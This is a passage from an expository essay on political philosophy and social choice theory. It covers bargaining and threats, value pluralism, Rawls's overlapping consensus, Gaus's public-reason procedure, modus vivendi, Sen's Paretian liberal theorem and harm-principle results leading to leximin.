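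This works because the majority's ideal needs few resources, but it fails if both groups always value twice the resources twice as much and want to use them in incompatible ways. Two such groups of equal strength would each get half of what they want by dividing everything equally, and trade could add little. They would do better if they could find what Forethought calls a hybrid good. For example, if one group wants blissful lives and the other wants wise ones, they could create lives that are both. If each group considered such lives 80% as good as its own ideal, each would get 80% of what it wants instead of half.

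Similar ideals may be harder to reconcile than different ones. Forethought imagines two people who both care about worship but disagree about which god. Either could probably make a better deal with an environmentalist than with the other worshipper. Timing also matters, because people of modest means may be content with goods they soon have enough of, but once they are very rich, what they still want may have no natural limit. A deal also leaves out any ideal whose supporters have no power, and a majority vote could ban something that only a minority values.

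Threats could do much more damage than any of this. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob pays her. Whether he pays or refuses, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice in it. Ord's reassurance about bad incentives doesn't apply to threats, because Bob can stop making offers but can't stop Alice from making threats.

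Forethought warns that even a few executed threats could destroy most of the value of such a future. Suppose that, on Bob's view, a unit of resources spent on cruelty does 100 times as much harm as a unit spent well does good. If threateners used 1% of all resources to carry out their threats, the harm would outweigh the good from the other 99%. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose resources to those who will. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make contracts that nobody can break, which would solve much of Ord's problem of trust. But the same technology could presumably bind people to their threats, so nobody could safely dismiss North's threat about the dam as a bluff.

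A law against threats could prevent this, but Forethought isn't sure that all parties would accept one or that it would last. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) restates one of Nash's axioms, that a player never gains by losing a strategy. North gets 12.5 with its threat and 11 without it, so it has no reason to agree to the law unless South can threaten it in return or a stronger power compels it. South could offer North 1.5 units to agree, but North would then gain as much as it does from the threat.

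## The case for rules that people with different ideals can accept

When North and South bargain, the terms depend on what each can do to the other. They might instead look for rules that each has reason to accept because of its own ideals, however powerful it is. This would be easy if everyone eventually shared the same ideals. Berlin thought they wouldn't, because genuine values conflict and no formula settles every conflict correctly. Philosophers call this view *value pluralism*.

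### From pluralism to liberalism?

Berlin and Williams (1994), in *Pluralism and Liberalism*, deny that values can be measured on a common scale or that any general rule of priority, such as "justice always beats loyalty", can settle conflicts between them. Pluralists must therefore reject both Harsanyi's sum and Rawls's strict priority for liberty, at least as truths about all cases. But Berlin and Williams think people can still have good reasons for a particular choice. Crowder (2017), in *The Philosophy of History*, adapts their example: a judge at a trial should put justice before loyalty, while a parent at a child's football match may do the reverse.

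Crowder's evidence for pluralism is that people often regret what they gave up even when they are sure they chose well. If a correct formula existed, he argues, they could follow it without regret. He admits this isn't a proof. A utilitarian can explain some of the regret, since someone still loses a field when a road is built that benefits thousands of people.

The political theorist William Galston argued roughly that if pluralism is true, people should be free to choose among values for themselves, so there is a strong presumption against interfering with people who aren't harming others. Richard Arneson rejects this argument in *Value pluralism does not support liberalism*. One difficulty is that liberty is itself among the conflicting values. If no ranking of values is right in every case, neither is the liberal one, and a traditional society that gives up some liberty for solidarity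 need not be making a mistake.

The philosopher John Gray accepts this conclusion. As Crowder explains, Gray thinks a pluralist can defend liberalism only where the local culture already supports it. Crowder objects that people could then argue for human rights only where they least need to. He believes pluralists should want a society to make room for as many genuine values as possible, and that liberal societies do this best. He adds that people who must choose without a formula need to be able to think for themselves. Galston puts more weight on toleration, which leaves more room for communities that don't prize independent thought.

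Crowder's argument gives pluralists a reason to favour liberalism, but not a conclusive one. A world that contains monasteries, clans and liberal cities might realise more values than a world of liberal societies alone. And many religious people believe there is one right way to live, so they can't accept rules justified only by the claim that no such way exists.

### Overlapping consensus

Rawls avoids this problem by starting from the fact that people disagree, without saying whether any of their views is right. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), which he later developed in *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that free people will always hold different religions and philosophies, and that only an oppressive state could make them share one. He therefore looks for principles that apply only to political and economic institutions and do not depend on Kant's ideal of autonomy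 or Mill's ideal of individuality.

An *overlapping consensus* exists when people with opposing doctrines support the same political principles, each for their own moral reasons. In Rawls's example, the three members are a believer whose religion teaches that faith must be free, a follower of Kant or Mill, and someone with no complete moral system who thinks that political values such as fair cooperation normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them.

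Rawls expects people with different ideals to agree on familiar rights and liberties, to give these priority over the general good, and to ensure that everyone has the means to use them. Such a consensus protects liberty strongly and gives everyone equal political rights. It settles much less about how to share wealth, because many versions of liberalism qualify, including some without the difference principle. For disputes about fundamentals, Rawls relies on *public reason*, the requirement that shared rules be justifiable to people with differing ideals. In practice, citizens should appeal to common sense and uncontroversial science instead of scripture or a disputed philosophy.

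Rawls seeks agreement only among "reasonable" people, roughly those willing to propose and keep fair terms and to accept that others will go on disagreeing with them. Critics object that he gets his consensus by excluding those who would refuse to join it. He partly concedes this. If someone thinks the salvation of a whole people justifies civil war, Rawls sees no alternative but to say that they are wrong, while asserting no more of his own philosophy than he needs to. He also doubts that classical utilitarians, who are a large group, can belong to the consensus, since suppressing some people's liberties might maximise welfare. But he hopes they can find indirect reasons to join.

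The philosopher Gerald Gaus thinks that even reasonable people disagree too much for Rawls's purposes. *The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus, 2018) divides a moral outlook into six elements, including a person's values, the categories they use and their predictions about what will happen. If each element has ten reasonable versions, there are a million possible outlooks, and 100,000 even if everyone has the same values. For example, people who agree that killing a person is wrong may disagree about abortion because only some of them believe that embryos have souls. The arithmetic doesn't show how often these outlooks lead to different rules, since all million could support a ban on murder. Gaus accepts that people may still agree on basic rules, but they seem much less likely to agree on a principle for sharing income.

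### Gaus's procedure

Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason* (2011) is about *social morality*, the rules that people demand of one another. In his *Précis* of the book, he argues that such demands are authoritarian if the people who receive them have no reason to accept the rule. He requires only that each person have sufficient reason of their own to prefer a rule to having no rule.

His test, as Lister (2011), in *The Order of Public Reason*, describes it in a review, works roughly like this:

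1. Imagine a slightly idealised version of each person, who reasons well but keeps that person's values. There is no veil of ignorance.
2. These people propose rules on some matter. A rule must be general and easy to understand, and it must not threaten anyone's basic good. Nobody may support a rule only because they know it will privilege them.
3. Each person ranks the proposals, and also the option of having no rule, by their own standards.
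4. Remove every rule that somebody ranks below "no rule".
5. Remove every rule that is worse than some other rule in everyone's ranking.
6. If several rules are left, social evolution selects one of them.

Suppose the question is what people owe the poor, and "no rule" means that nobody may demand help. Ann wants equality, Bob thinks people should get what they deserve, and Cara distrusts compulsion. The table gives their rankings, from 1 (best) to 6 (worst).

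| Option | Ann | Bob | Cara | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal incomes | 1 | 6 | 6 | Removed at step 4 |
| Help for everyone in need | 2 | 5 | 5 | Removed at step 4 |
| Help for people unable to work | 3 | 1 | 2 | Remains |
| Emergency help only | 4 | 2 | 1 | Remains |
| Emergency help, with recipients' names published | 5 | 3 | 3 | Removed at step 5 |
| No rule | 6 | 4 | 4 | – |

To choose between the two remaining rules, Gaus relies on the advantage of following the same rule as everyone else. He would not use a vote or a bargain, because people would also disagree about which procedure to use. Suppose that in a large society, each person values their favourite rule at 3 and the other at 2, multiplied by the share of people who follow it. Once more than 60% of people follow the emergency rule, even those who prefer the rule of helping everyone unable to work do better by following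 it too. An accident of history could bring a rule to that point. Gaus holds that the rule people settle on then has real moral authority, although the other rule could have had it instead.

Lister asks why the same reasoning doesn't apply to voting. Most people would rather have majority rule than no way of deciding, and many societies already use it. If an accident of history can justify a rule about poverty, it should also be able to justify a voting procedure. This objection seems right. Gaus does want a democratic state to define and protect rights, but he would let it decide less than most democracies do now.

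Gaus's test protects liberty well, because it gives no authority to a rule that someone has good reason to reject. He also thinks people would accept rights to free thought, privacy and private property, which let each person decide some matters by their own standards. The test treats people as equals in that everyone's reasons count, but it doesn't aim at equal shares. Every rule must benefit everyone by their own standards, so a rule that would greatly help most people fails if one person has sufficient reason to prefer no rule. If having no rule means that North and South are governed separately, and both care only about welfare, neither the single plan nor the compulsory sharing pact passes.

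### Who gains from a veto?

In the example, Ann needs a rule most but has the least influence over which one is chosen. She ranks "no rule" last, so she removes nothing at step 4. Bob and Cara can live comfortably without a rule, and they remove the two rules that Ann likes best. "No rule" works much like the disagreement point in a bargain.

Gaus (2013), in *On Theorizing about Public Reason*, denies that anyone can simply veto morality. A person needs sufficient reason to reject a rule, and thinking it second best isn't enough. The test can also count against the status quo, since a custom that makes women obey their brothers has no authority if women have good reason to prefer no rule. But neither reply helps Ann much, because Bob objects on principle. Lister reports that Gaus himself doubts strong duties to help the poor can pass the test, because people who believe in desert would refuse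 to aid the "undeserving".

Ann's better reply is that Bob's and Cara's wealth depends on property rules, which she must also be able to accept. Suppose the three consider property and poverty together. Ann might prefer having no property rules to having strict property rights without help for the poor. Bob and Cara might accept help for everyone in need if the alternative was to lose secure property. Property rights would then pass the test only if they came with generous help. Gaus evaluates rules one at a time, so how he divides up the questions can determine who can veto what. He could answer that people learn and enforce rules separately. But the rules about property and poverty affect each other so closely that his procedure only weakly supports his conclusion that the state should do far less than it does now.

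Bob's veto also depends on how much the procedure idealises him. If he opposes help for everyone in need only because he wrongly believes that most poor people are idle, a better-informed Bob might support it. Gaus wants the idealised people to stay close to the real ones, so that the reasons are still their own. This makes the test more faithful to Bob but leaves Ann worse off because of his mistake.

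### Terms of peace

Gray asks for less agreement than either Rawls or Gaus. His *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) traces liberal toleration to two projects. In passages quoted in Mere Orthodoxy's *Gray on the Two Faces of Liberalism*, he associates Locke and Kant with the search for one ideal form of life, and Hobbes and Hume with the search for terms of peace among different ways of life. He prefers the second project, which he says people can pursue "in many regimes". Its aim is a *modus vivendi*, a set of terms that rival groups accept without agreeing on what justifies them. Under such terms, North could be a theocracy and South a commune.

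Peace benefits nearly everyone, but a modus vivendi need not include much liberty or fairness. For example, separate rule could be a modus vivendi even if North's army dominated South. Gray holds that some things are evils in any way of life, which sets a minimum, but above that minimum a liberal state has no special claim to be better than other peaceful regimes. *Can Modus Vivendi Save Liberalism from Moralism?* argues that many liberals will think this gives up too much.

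Some people reject even peace. Hausheer, in *Imperial tendency lurking in liberalism*, imagines a member of a warrior class who would rather dominate others, or die fighting, than coexist with them. He adds that groups disagree about what counts as peaceful coexistence. North's missionaries may think they are coexisting peacefully with South when they preach in its markets, while South considers the preaching an intrusion. Gray can reply that most ways of life do better in peace and that their members may defend themselves against the warrior, but then he too has given up on terms that everyone can accept.

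Rawls's main worry about a modus vivendi is that it won't last. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both believed that rulers should suppress heresy, so each side would tolerate the other only until it was strong enough to suppress it. In an overlapping consensus, people keep to the terms even when their own group becomes dominant, because they believe the terms are right.

A truce can be sturdier than this suggests. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that self-interested parties may accept losing an election because they expect to win later ones. Suppose two groups take turns in government and each gets 6 a year on average. If they fight for sole control, the winner gets 10 and the loser 0, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 2. A group does better to keep the agreement unless its chance of winning a fight is above 80%.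 Such a truce would survive ordinary changes in power, but not if one group became overwhelmingly strong.

Rawls also thinks a truce can grow into a consensus. People may accept toleration reluctantly and then come to value it. Most of them have never worked out exactly how their politics fits their religion, so if they later find a conflict, they may revise the religious doctrine instead of giving up toleration. The Catholic Church endorsed religious freedom in 1965, at the Second Vatican Council. But in Rawls's account, the truce must already guarantee liberal rights, and under a truce on the dominant side's terms, the weaker side might only learn to submit. Doctrines can also become less tolerant. Rawls promises stability only as long as the views that support the consensus are "not revised", which is a large assumption to make over centuries.

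### Justifying the requirement itself

Many people don't think that rules have to be justifiable to everyone who lives under them. A believer may hold that God's law binds people whether or not they can see any reason to obey it. Steven Wall has argued that the requirement of public justification therefore doesn't meet its own standard, because it can't itself be justified to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* lists this as the self-refutation objection.

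Gaus replies that his test applies to the rules people impose on one another, not to philosophical theories about those rules. If every claim in a theory had to be uncontroversial, he writes, the theory could only be "a list of platitudes". This reply removes the contradiction, but the believer still needs a reason to adopt the test.

Gaus bases a case for such rules on the way people blame each other. If you resent someone for breaking a rule, you assume they could have seen that they shouldn't break it and did so anyway. If they couldn't have seen this, even by reasoning as carefully as anyone could expect, your resentment is misplaced. So people who want to hold one another responsible need rules that others have reason to accept. Gaus discusses religious parents who refuse medical treatment for a child. People who think the parents are sincerely mistaken will blame them less, although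 they may still punish them.

This is a plausible account of blame, but it does much less to limit the use of force. Gaus would lock up a Nazi leader who could not see that his crimes were wrong. A believer could likewise compel unbelievers to obey God's law without resenting them. To object, Gaus needs the further moral claim that people owe one another reasons as equals, which this believer denies. The unbelievers may then have to settle for whatever peace terms the believer prefers to a fight.

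## Whether liberty can be combined with unanimity and equality

Most people have some preferences about how others live. A believer may want everyone to obey God's law, for example. Even when nobody uses force, such preferences can make individual liberty inconsistent with the Pareto principle.

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Amartya Sen (1970) starts from a common complaint that majority rule is illiberal. In his example, if someone wants pink walls, society should allow it even if most people would like the walls to be white. It should also let people sleep on their backs or their bellies, whatever a nosy majority thinks. Sen proved that a very weak form of this idea conflicts even with unanimity.

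### Sen's theorem

The theorem is about methods for turning people's preferences into a social ranking of arrangements. An arrangement here is a complete description of society, down to the colour of everyone's walls. Geist (2009), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, sets out three conditions:

1. *Unrestricted domain*: the method works whatever preferences people have.
2. *Weak Pareto*: society follows unanimous preferences.
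3. *Minimal liberty*: at least two people each have the final say over at least one pair of arrangements, so society ranks that pair as the person does.

Sen also requires that the ranking contain no cycles, so that any finite list of options has at least one that no other option beats. He proved that no method can satisfy all of these requirements.

His example involves one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, Prude and Lewd.

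| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| Best | No one reads it | Prude reads it |
| Middle | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Worst | Lewd reads it | No one reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let Lewd read it, because he thinks Lewd reading it would be more dangerous. Lewd would enjoy the book but would rather Prude read it, because his "desire to corrupt exceeds his desire to enjoy his own corruption" (G. A. Cohen, quoted in Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude*, 2009).

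Suppose each man has the final say over whether he reads the book or nobody does. Then:

1. Prude prefers "no one" to "Prude reads", so society ranks "no one" above "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers "Lewd reads" to "no one", so society ranks "Lewd reads" above "no one".
3. Both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by weak Pareto society ranks "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads".

Whichever option society picks, it ranks another one higher. The proof requires even less than minimal liberty, since Prude needs only a right to refuse the book and Lewd only a right to read it.

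The same problem can arise when the two rights have no option in common. Suppose Ann has the final say between *x* and *y*, and Bob between *z* and *w*. Ann's ranking is *w*, *x*, *y*, *z* and Bob's is *y*, *z*, *w*, *x*. Ann's right puts *x* above *y*, and Bob's puts *z* above *w*. Both prefer *y* to *z* and *w* to *x*, so the resulting ranking is again circular.

Society could give up on having a best option and choose from each pair as it comes up, but sooner or later all three options will be available at once. Geist points out that if society may not then choose any option that a right or a unanimous preference counts against, it has nothing left to choose, and the impossibility returns.

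### When rights clash with each other

The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed in "A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim" (1974) that stronger rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann and Bob are neighbours, and each may paint their own house white or blue. Ann is a conformist who wants the houses to match, and Bob is a nonconformist who wants them to differ. If each has the final say whenever two arrangements differ only in the colour of their own house, society must rank the arrangements as follows:

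- Both white is better than Ann blue and Bob white, because Ann wants to match.
- Ann blue and Bob white is better than both blue, because Bob wants to differ.
- Both blue is better than Ann white and Bob blue, because Ann wants to match.
- Ann white and Bob blue is better than both white, because Bob wants to differ.

Whatever colours the houses are, one of the neighbours wants to repaint. Sen's minimal liberty avoids this problem because it can give each person the final say over just one pair of alternatives. But people who are allowed to choose the colour of their own house normally expect to do so whatever colour the house next door is.

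Gibbard considered protecting only unconditional preferences, such as wanting a white house whatever the neighbours do. Neither Ann nor Bob has a preference like that, so neither would have a protected claim. This removes the circle, but it is odd that people would lose their right to choose a colour by caring about their neighbour's choice. It also doesn't help with the book, because Prude's preference not to read it is unconditional.

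### Discounting meddlesome preferences

A natural response to Sen is that society should ignore Prude's opinion about what Lewd reads and Lewd's opinion about what Prude reads. Society then has no reason to rank "Prude reads" above "Lewd reads", so it can let Lewd have the book. Mori's society does this when it lets two neighbours drink although both would prefer that neither did.

It is hard to decide which preferences are meddlesome, because a ranking doesn't include people's reasons. Geist notes that Prude may be worried about how Lewd will behave after reading the book. Suppose North and South are deciding whether to open a casino. North would prefer to have none, but would rather run one itself, under strict rules, than live next to a badly run one in South. South's people want to gamble, but would rather do it across the border than have a casino at home. North and South have the same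 rankings as Prude and Lewd, but neither is meddling. A planner who dismissed North's worries about a casino in South would be ignoring a possible harm.

Sen suggested in "Liberty, Unanimity and Rights" (1976) that people could discount their own preferences about other people's business. Prude might prefer that Lewd not read the book, but not want this preference to count, because what Lewd reads is up to Lewd. Sen proved that one person who respects everyone else's rights in this way is enough to remove the conflict. This solution is attractive because no official has to judge anybody's motives, but it depends on somebody being tolerant, and a society needs rights most when people are intolerant.

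The opposite approach is to limit liberty. The economists Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberals have no general presumption in favour of free choice when one person's choice affects another's welfare. In a short reply to them, *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1971) objected that liberty would then protect people only when nobody minded what they did. It would not protect someone who wants to read a book, wear a dress or express a view that others disapprove of. It would also add nothing to the Pareto principle, so the two couldn't conflict. Sen called this kind of liberalism an "empty box".

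Mill's view falls between these positions. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green 2019) explains that Mill distinguished people's interests from their preferences, and would let a person or group act as they like if they don't damage anyone else's interests. Lewd may therefore read the book even if Prude hates the idea, as long as it doesn't damage Prude's interests. North's complaint about a badly run casino would count if the casino brought crime across the border, but not if North merely found gambling sinful.

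Green proves that Mill's rule and the Pareto principle approve exactly the same changes if people's preferences meet certain conditions. One condition, which Green calls non-paternalism, is that people don't oppose a change that everyone else accepts and that doesn't harm their own interests. Prude doesn't meet this condition if Lewd's reading does him no harm, because he opposes it anyway. Lewd doesn't meet it either, because he wants Prude to read the book when Prude would rather not. So liberty and unanimity can be combined among people who defer to one another about their own lives. But Mill's rule requires someone to decide what people's interests are, and a devout community may sincerely believe that a neighbour's sins endanger everyone.

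### Rights as limits on the options

Nozick replied to Sen that rights limit society's options rather than rank them. The economist Robert Sugden also argued that Sen had misdescribed liberty. In Sugden's view, liberty concerns what people are free to choose, not whether a social ranking agrees with what they want.

A version with two copies of the book illustrates this view. Suppose Prude loses 1 unit of welfare if he reads a copy and 2 if Lewd does, while Lewd gains 1 if he reads a copy and 2 if Prude does. The table gives Prude's welfare first, then Lewd's.

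| | Lewd doesn't read | Lewd reads |
|---|---|---|
| Prude doesn't read | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Prude reads | −1, 2 | −3, 3 |

Prude is better off not reading, and Lewd is better off reading, whatever the other does. If each uses his freedom as he likes, only Lewd reads, and Prude gets −2 and Lewd 1. Both would do better if only Prude read, with Prude getting −1 and Lewd 2.

Nozick's view avoids the circle but gives up the Pareto principle. That seems acceptable in the case of the book, since the unanimous preference depends partly on each man's interest in the other's private life. It is harder to accept when people are worried about real harm, as North is about the casino.

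In 1992, the economists Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Kotaro Suzumura developed the idea that a right is a set of permitted actions. Theorists call this a *game form*, meaning the rules of a game without the players' preferences. Their example, which Geist summarises, also has a conformist and a nonconformist. Applied to Ann and Bob's houses, the rankings are:

| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
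| Best | Both white | Ann blue, Bob white |
| Next | Both blue | Ann white, Bob blue |
| Next | Ann blue, Bob white | Both white |
| Worst | Ann white, Bob blue | Both blue |

Ann and Bob must each buy paint without knowing what the other will buy, and both try to avoid the worst result for themselves. Ann chooses blue, because white might leave her house white and Bob's blue. Bob chooses white, because blue might leave both houses blue. So Ann's house is blue and Bob's is white. Ann would have preferred both houses white, which differs from this outcome only in the colour of her own house. On Sen's definition, society has therefore failed to respect her right, even though nobody stopped her from buying white paint.

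This is a convincing argument that having a right to choose is different from getting the result one prefers. Sen replied that people can also have their liberty respected without choosing anything, as when a doctor gives an unconscious patient the treatment the patient would have chosen. He also argued that people need to look at results when deciding which rights to have. For example, the freedom to avoid other people's smoke could be protected by a ban on smoking or by a right to leave the room, and the two have very different results.

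Game forms seem to describe most legal rights better than Sen's condition does. But they don't solve his problem, because people who follow the rules can still end up with a result that all of them like less than another. For example, everyone at a party may want to leave and be free to, but stay because they think the others are having fun. A welfarist who ranks results has to count this as a failure, while for Nozick it is only a disappointment.

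### A contract between Prude and Lewd

Prude and Lewd could make a deal. If Prude promises to read his copy and Lewd promises not to read his, Prude gets −1 instead of −2 and Lewd gets 2 instead of 1. Gibbard argued that people may waive their rights, and Geist's summary shows why Prude might want to. If both men insist on their rights, Lewd reads the book, which is Prude's worst outcome. Chang similarly lets everyone waive a claim to the fairest arrangement.

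Both men would have a reason to cheat, though. Prude could avoid a loss of 1 by only pretending to read, and Lewd could gain 1 by reading in secret. Sen objected that enforcing the contract would require the sort of policing that liberals fear, since someone would have to check that Prude was really reading and not just turning the pages. Ord's vegetarians have a similar problem, but an observer can tell whether people eat meat without knowing what they are thinking.

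Sen also doubted that people with such preferences would always want to sign a contract, since someone can prefer a result without being willing to bargain for it. Lewd might like the thought of Prude reading the book but not want to bind him to do it. Prude might hate the thought of Lewd reading it but feel that he has no business paying Lewd to stop.

If both men sign freely and keep their word, neither seems to have lost any liberty. Anyone who thinks people can give up their rights can therefore accept the result, but someone who thinks people should never bargain over what they read will not. North and South could also solve their problem by treaty, and inspectors could easily tell whether South had opened a casino. But contracts are much less useful in a large society, where millions of strangers may dislike what one person reads. They would all have to agree on who should pay, and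 each would have a reason to leave it to the others.

### Non-domination and a milder axiom

We can also escape the theorem by dropping unrestricted domain and considering only societies where nobody has preferences like Prude's and Lewd's. Geist finds this restriction hard to motivate, since such a small and ordinary example is enough to cause the conflict.

Republicans have a further reason not to rely on restricting preferences. Pettit had suggested that his idea of freedom resembles Sen's, and List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?*, formalises republican freedom to compare the two. The resulting condition is very similar in form to Sen's, so republican freedom also conflicts with weak Pareto when people may have any preferences. List argues that republicans cannot easily avoid this conflict by restricting preferences. Pettit's example of the doorkeeper helps show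 why. If people were free only as long as their neighbours had no wish to control them, their freedom would depend on the neighbours' goodwill.

A republican could instead give up weak Pareto, which would fit the republican objection to North's kindly rule over South. But the republican would then have to tell people that an arrangement they all prefer is not better.

Some liberty axioms are compatible with unanimity. In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) uses one that requires a planner to follow a person's preference when everyone else is indifferent, as they might be about the colour of that person's shirt. He also assumes that the planner respects unanimous preferences between riskless outcomes. In his model, these two assumptions hold exactly when the planner uses a weighted sum of utilities, like Harsanyi's, and takes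 account of people's views about probabilities in a certain way.

The axiom does not answer Sen. Prude is not indifferent to what Lewd reads, so the axiom does not help Lewd. It also follows from a standard form of the Pareto principle, which makes it resemble the kind of liberalism that Sen called an empty box.

Even this mild axiom causes problems when people disagree about facts. Suppose Ann thinks that 60% is the most plausible chance of rain and Bob thinks it is 61%. Each person's gambles about their own affairs depend on their own estimate, and the planner can't treat both estimates as the most plausible. Under Nakamura's conditions, the planner therefore has to give at least one of them a weight of zero, which leaves that person out of the weighted sum altogether.

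### Protecting people after a loss

The economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani propose a different liberty principle, *Non-Interference*, which concerns changes in one person's welfare that leave everyone else's the same. Veneziani, Michele Lombardi and Kaname Miyagishima illustrate it in an LSE blog post. Suppose society has chosen a flat tax over a progressive one. Before the tax takes effect, you break your leg, which makes you worse off but affects nobody else. If you still prefer the flat tax, society should not switch to the progressive one, because that would punish you for your bad luck.

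The full principle covers gains as well as losses. Suppose society prefers one arrangement to another, and then a single person's welfare rises in both or falls in both. If that person is still better off in the arrangement society preferred, society must not reverse its ranking. This veto is quite weak, because society may become indifferent between the two arrangements, and because the principle doesn't apply if the person's welfare rises in one and falls in the other.

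Mariotti and Veneziani (2017), in *The Liberal Ethics of Non-Interference*, prove that any rule satisfying both the full principle and weak Pareto must be dictatorial, meaning that society prefers whatever makes one particular person better off. The dictator's rule satisfies the principle because changes in anyone else's welfare make no difference to it. The rules that most people would prefer to a dictator all seem to violate at least one of the two conditions in some cases.

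Suppose Ann and Bob could have welfare of 9 and 1, or of 3 and 2. Adding up welfare favours (9, 1), by 10 to 5. Ann then has an accident that would leave her with 1.9 in the first case and 1.5 in the second. She still prefers the first, but the totals are now 2.9 and 3.5, so the sum favours the second. Multiplying their welfare leads to the same reversal. Leximin fails when people gain. It favours (3, 2) over (9, 1), because the worse-off person has more. If Bob's welfare then rises from 2 to 8 in (3, 2) and from 1 to 7 in (9, 1), he still prefers the option where Ann has 3, but leximin now favours (9, 7) over (3, 8).

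### From non-interference to equality, and back again

Restricting the principle to losses avoids dictatorship. Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014), in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle*, call this version the Weak Harm Principle. They prove that leximin is the only rule that satisfies it, strong Pareto and *anonymity*, and can compare any two arrangements. Anonymity requires that it make no difference who has which level of welfare.

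Ann's accident shows why. Suppose, contrary to leximin, that society prefers (9, 1) to (3, 2):

1. Lower Ann's welfare to 1.9 in the first arrangement and 1.5 in the second. Bob's welfare stays the same.
2. Ann still prefers the first arrangement, so the principle forbids society to prefer (1.5, 2) to (1.9, 1).
3. By anonymity, (1.5, 2) is exactly as good as (2, 1.5).
4. Both people have more in (2, 1.5) than in (1.9, 1), so by strong Pareto it is better.
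5. Society must therefore prefer (1.5, 2) to (1.9, 1), which the principle forbids.

So society can't prefer (9, 1) to (3, 2). It can't be indifferent either, because then making both people in (3, 2) very slightly worse off would cause society to prefer (9, 1), which the same argument rules out. Society must therefore prefer (3, 2), as leximin requires.

This is surprising, because none of the premises is about equality. Lombardi and colleagues show that anonymity is essential to the result. Without it, society could always favour Ann and consider Bob only when Ann's welfare is the same in both arrangements. Strong Pareto is also necessary. For example, a society that ranks arrangements only by how many people have welfare of at least 5 would satisfy anonymity and the Weak Harm Principle but rank (10, 0) above (4, 3).

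Leximin is sensitive to tiny errors in measuring welfare. Requiring society to rank arrangements continuously avoids this, but the ranking can then no longer satisfy strong Pareto. If weak Pareto replaces strong Pareto, maximin is the only rule left. This doesn't contradict Kaplow and Shavell's theorem, because maximin is a welfarist rule.

The version of the principle that covers only gains has the opposite result. *An Impossibility Result for Social Welfare Relations in Infinitely-Lived Societies* (Lombardi and Veneziani, 2009) reports that it leads to *leximax*, which ranks arrangements by the welfare of the best-off person and breaks ties by the next best-off. Suppose society preferred (3, 2) to (9, 1), and Bob's welfare rose to 8 in the first arrangement and 7 in the second, as before. Bob would still prefer the first, so society could not prefer (9, 7) to (3, 8). But it must, because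 (3, 8) is as good as (8, 3) by anonymity, and (9, 7) is better than (8, 3) for both people. Society must therefore prefer (9, 1) to (3, 2).

Society therefore cannot protect people against reversals after both losses and gains if it also accepts anonymity and strong Pareto. Lombardi and Veneziani prove a similar result for an endless series of generations. Suppose one policy gives every generation a welfare of 5, and another gives the first generation 1 and every later generation 9. Society must choose the first policy to satisfy protection after losses, but the second to satisfy protection after gains.

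A liberal could reasonably argue that losses matter more, since people who have just suffered one have a stronger claim to protection than people who have just had good luck. But that argument is about helping the unlucky, and it already leans towards equality. If liberty means being left alone when one's affairs affect nobody else, it is hard to see why it should apply only after a loss.

### Do these principles describe liberty?

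Much depends on how much more an accident may harm someone under one arrangement than under another. Ann loses 7.1 units from her accident under the first arrangement but only 1.5 under the second. Her advantage from the first arrangement therefore shrinks from 6 units to 0.4, while Bob still loses a whole unit by it. A utilitarian who changes sides does so because Ann now has much less at stake, not to punish her.

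Lombardi and colleagues expect this objection and reply that the principle is meant to protect people from interference, so the size of the changes is at best irrelevant. But the broken leg example makes the principle attractive partly because readers are likely to imagine the same loss under either tax. If the loss had to be the same number of units in both arrangements, adding up welfare would never cause a reversal, because the difference between the totals wouldn't change. Multiplying welfare would never cause one if the loss had to be the same fraction. Mariotti and Veneziani (2013), in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements*, also find that some restricted versions of the principle are compatible with standard rules. So the case for leximin depends on accepting the principle even for very unequal losses.

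A bigger problem is that the choice between the two arrangements does not concern only Ann. Her accident affects nobody else, but Bob gets 1 under the first arrangement and 2 under the second. Mill wanted people to be free in matters that concern only themselves, and a tax system is not such a matter. Sen's condition is closer to Mill's view because it applies to particular choices, such as what to read or what colour to paint a wall.

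Welfare levels also don't show how people came to have them. Ann may have fallen from 9 to 1.9 because she broke her leg, because someone robbed her or because the police locked her up. Her welfare is the same in all three cases, but other people interfered with her only in the last two. Nozick would therefore reject anonymity as a rule about welfare. For him it is crucial whether Wilt Chamberlain earned his money or a thief stole the same amount, and anonymity doesn't take this into account.

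According to the LSE post, libertarians must either accept redistribution, including progressive taxes, or reconsider the harm principle. One reader reasonably objected that classical liberals care about negative freedom. Libertarians like Nozick can instead deny that welfare levels are enough to rank societies. The theorem is a stronger challenge to people who judge societies by welfare and also want to protect individuals from interference.

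In the case of North and South, neither leximin nor leximax ranks the options by how much compulsion they involve. Leximin ranks the compulsory sharing pact first, and leximax ranks the single plan first. Both rank separate rule second, although it is the only option without compulsion between the communities.

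## Whether people should share one way of life

If Prude and Lewd had ranked the options in the same order, liberty and unanimity would not have conflicted, because each man would have chosen what they both wanted. People who share a way of life have fewer conflicts of this kind. They may also find it easier to trust one another and to pay for things together, which gives even a liberal some reason to take uniformity seriously.

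### Shared morals as a social bond

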